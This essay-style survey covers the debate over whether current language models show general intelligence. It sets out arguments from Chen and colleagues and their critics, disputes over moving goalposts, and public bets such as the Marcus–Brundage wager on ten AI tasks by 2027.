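Inference to the best explanation means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. For example, a teacher who sees a pupil solve an unfamiliar problem and explain the solution infers that the pupil understands it, without looking inside the pupil's head. Daily Nous quotes Chen and colleagues on such inferences: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." They think we should judge machines the same way.

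They say that people clearly have general intelligence, that a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, and that any exact threshold in between is arbitrary. According to Johnson, they require both breadth, across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those fields. The calculator has depth in arithmetic but no breadth. Their three levels of evidence make rival explanations harder to believe. Stock replies might explain how a program holds a passable conversation, but they don't explain much once it also solves doctoral-level problems in several fields.

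The main rival explanation is that language models only recombine patterns from their training text. If so, they should fail at new problems. When a model solves one, a critic can answer that it wasn't new enough, and can say the same after each later success. Chen and colleagues regard a hypothesis defended this way as dogma. The charge is fair against a critic who never says what would be new enough, but not against one who names in advance a problem that would count.

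### Bodies, autonomy and world knowledge

Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't need a body. Besides the example of Stephen Hawking, they imagine an alien that communicates only by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat, and they expect people to call both intelligent. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, replied that critics think general intelligence requires getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it, as Hawking did, not that bodies are special in themselves. This requirement counts against a model that only answers questions, but less against a coding agent, which runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.

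Chen and colleagues admit that models don't set their own goals, and that even agents usually act only after a user starts them. They compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Conner thinks this argument moves too quickly, because forming new goals in new situations may be part of general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra did a little of this in ARC-AGI-3 when it worked out the aim of nearly every game, but it was still following an instruction to play.

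Another objection is that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Paired questions, like the one about the car wash, test this ability directly, and most models did worse on them than people. So by this definition, language models have a model of the world but don't use it reliably.

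Models also need far more data than children. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good a player as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but the slow learner will be far behind if both take up a new game. A forecast about jobs depends on how fast a system learns new work, so the objection matters more for the forecast than for whether models are intelligent today.

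### Similar answers from different processes

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Their success didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

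The strongest evidence in the reply comes from a 2025 study of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident verdicts, even when told in the prompt that the evidence was uncertain. Suppose a person rates 90 of 100 sources and declines to rate the other 10 because the evidence is doubtful. A model that confidently rates all 100 can match the person's 90 ratings and get a perfect score on a test that counts only agreement, because the test ignores the 10 sources the person didn't rate.

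The study identifies where people and models will behave differently, so it is more useful for a forecast than a general claim that their processes differ. The unintended rules that models gave for ConceptARC puzzles are similar evidence. The study also weakens Chen and colleagues' answer that people, too, have false memories and state them confidently. A commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of their own answers are shaky.

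Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that people can game benchmarks. They give the example of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by using conversational tricks on gullible judges. They also cite a 2025 study in which medical models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that answers a question about an X-ray without seeing it must be using a shortcut. Quattrociocchi and colleagues look instead for reliability in unfamiliar situations, persistent goals, and less dependence on people to set up and correct the work.

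Most of their evidence predates the strongest systems of 2026. The studies of news sources and medical questions date from 2025, and two analyses of which jobs AI can do first appeared in 2023. The estimate they cite, that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, is itself a forecast. They discount early AI proofs of Erdős problems as the result of quickly searching and recombining known techniques, a view they attribute to the mathematician Terence Tao. They wrote this before an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in May. The model may have recombined known techniques there too, but experts called the refutation a milestone, so its success can no longer be explained by the problem being obscure.

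Chen and colleagues' evidence is just as old. The conversation test dates from March 2025, and the mathematics results from 2026 would strengthen their case. But the agents' rejected research papers and failed freelance projects from the same year fit the complaint about unreliability. Repeating the news-source study with current models would show whether its finding still holds.

### Whether a known mechanism explains intelligence away

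On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more basic objection to judging by behaviour. In principle, a huge table could list a suitable reply to every possible message. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. There are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible 100-character messages made from 26 letters and a space, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin says the size doesn't matter because the table only has to be conceivable.

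The table shows that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but we can still infer intelligence when it best explains the behaviour. Nobody could build the table, so it can't be why a real model answers well. Maudlin makes a better point about background information. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that many people have been making imitation fruit. Similarly, knowing that engineers trained a model to produce humanlike text is a reason to demand more evidence of intelligence from it than from a person.

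In *AI and the human mind*, a letter that *Nature* published in April, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, so intelligence is the best explanation available. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising text prediction. Vannacci considers this a sufficient explanation, so to establish general AI, someone would have to show that the mechanism can't fully account for the behaviour. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci's longer account in Italian, adds that a system can be very complex without being mysterious.

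But engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing how it found a particular proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four people who wrote the comment, says in Johnson's article, "we do not understand why we were successful." Vannacci's test would also rule out too much. No program could pass it, because a program's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. People would fail it too if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the firing of nerve cells, but nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent.

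*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the comment's argument to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does rather than what it is made of. Someone can reject functionalism and still accept behaviour as evidence, as people do with one another. And a forecast of what machines will do doesn't depend on whether they are truly intelligent. If a machine could do every job without true intelligence, the common-sense and easy–hard arguments would still have failed as predictions.

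### Who moved the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop treating it as a sign of intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think companies and researchers have instead weakened the meaning of "AGI" from robust competence in unfamiliar settings to good benchmark scores. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition is demanding, but it also defines intelligence by behaviour, so it gives little support to their complaint about relying on behaviour.

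Replacing a test is reasonable when people can pass it without the ability it was meant to measure. In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 defends each of ARC Prize's successive tests as a new step in a research programme. But a sceptic who expected machines to fail the old test should still adjust their forecast after machines pass it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues list standards but give no score or task that would change their minds. When another commenter asked Maudlin whether outputs alone could ever be good enough, he said no. It is also unclear what failure would lead Chen and colleagues to withdraw their claim, since they excuse errors, slow learning and a lack of initiative.

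They also don't use the definition most forecasters use. They start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then compare it with individual people. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which is where the confusion with forecasts begins. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), compares the definitions of three groups of forecasters.

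| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, an expert panel | AI beats the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050 (median) |
| AI Futures Project | AI can take over the coding at an AI company | 2028 for one of its forecasters |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |

An ordinary adult is generally intelligent but would fail LEAP's test badly. So Chen and colleagues could be right that general intelligence is already here, and LEAP's experts could still be right about 2050. Company heads define AGI in still other ways. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang, earlier in 2026, counted an agent as AGI if it could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

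### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Marcus has named results that would count against him, which his joint reply with Quattrociocchi and Capraro doesn't do. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks. They describe four as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the best people can do. The table groups the tasks in the order listed.

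| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The best people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check |

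Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. At those odds, a bettor in Brundage's position would need to be about 91% sure of winning (20,000/22,000) to expect to break even. But both men have promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the outcome affects only who picks the charities. A panel of judges will decide who wins and can allow some tailoring to each task, using about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but not ten completely separate systems.

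According to *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, AI at the end of 2025 could perhaps do the novel task but could not do four of the ten tasks. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in January 2025, long before the systems of 2026 existed.

AI has since come closer to completing two more of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra learned nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, though these are much simpler than most video games. OpenAI's model produced computer-checkable versions of many of its own results, but the bet requires doing this for other people's proofs, and a later clarification requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. Long creative work seems further off. In a mid-2026 check of one forecaster's list, *Hurtling through 2026*, two AI models judged that no AI could yet turn a one-paragraph prompt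 into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired example.

The three prize-calibre tasks will probably decide the bet, because Brundage needs at least one of them even if AI manages the other seven. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality. Fewer than eight would be weak evidence against it, since most adults couldn't do more than about four.

The film and novel tasks bear on the common-sense argument, because they require working out motives and inferring what isn't stated. A win for Brundage would also count heavily against the first-step argument, at least if closely related systems did most of the tasks. The bet tests little of the easy–hard argument, because it leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus and Brundage excluded these partly so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

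### Other public bets

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI training company Mechanize, that AI would not match the best human papers in number theory. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), an AI system must, by March 2030, write papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025, without mathematical guidance and for at most $100,000 of computing each. Litt, who will judge the result, gave odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if he thinks AI has less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

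By February 2026 Litt had changed his mind. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as writing, "I now expect to lose this bet." If his estimate of AI's chance of success rose from below 25% to above 50%, he must have considered that year's evidence at least three times as likely if AI was going to succeed as if it was not. Traders on a prediction market put the chance at 63% in the spring of 2026. A win for Besiroglu would show that competition mathematics was a real step toward research, contrary to the first-step argument. It would also support the easy–hard argument's claim that work people find hard may be easy for machines.

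Besiroglu took the sceptical side of an earlier bet, in which he and Matthew Barnett offered even odds that at most one of several milestones would be reached by 1 January 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% on every part of a broad knowledge test, and a training run on hardware that would cost a billion dollars to rent. In early 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put the pair's chance of winning at 8%. These milestones test forecasts of scores and spending, and someone who holds the first-step argument could accept that all of them will be met without giving up the argument.

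The largest recent bet is on economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an August agreement in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. His side would break even on average if the chance of that were 20%. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise would not win the bet, because output would still be 4% below the peak.

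A win for MacAskill's side would count against all three arguments, because growth that fast would be hard to explain unless machines could do most kinds of work. A win for Moll's side would be much weaker evidence for them, since general AI could arrive in 2031 and take years to spread.

The same is true of a three-year wager that Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander in February 2026. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer wants people to judge AI by what it does now instead of by predictions. His terms include that the top 1% still receive less than 35% of income and that college graduates still earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school education. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen takes deBoer's side on all but one of the terms, yet expects models to beat benchmarks faster than even optimists think. An offer also commits only the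 person who makes it, so Musk wasn't committed to anything when Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly challenged him over general AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*.

None of these bets is a good test of the easy–hard argument's claim about seeing and moving. Brooks's scorecard has clear dates for robots and cars, but nobody has bet money against it. The bet in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet Gary Marcus vs Nathan Young* (2025), which closes at the end of 2026, compares Waymo's driverless taxis with Tesla's, but the argument is about how machines compare with people.
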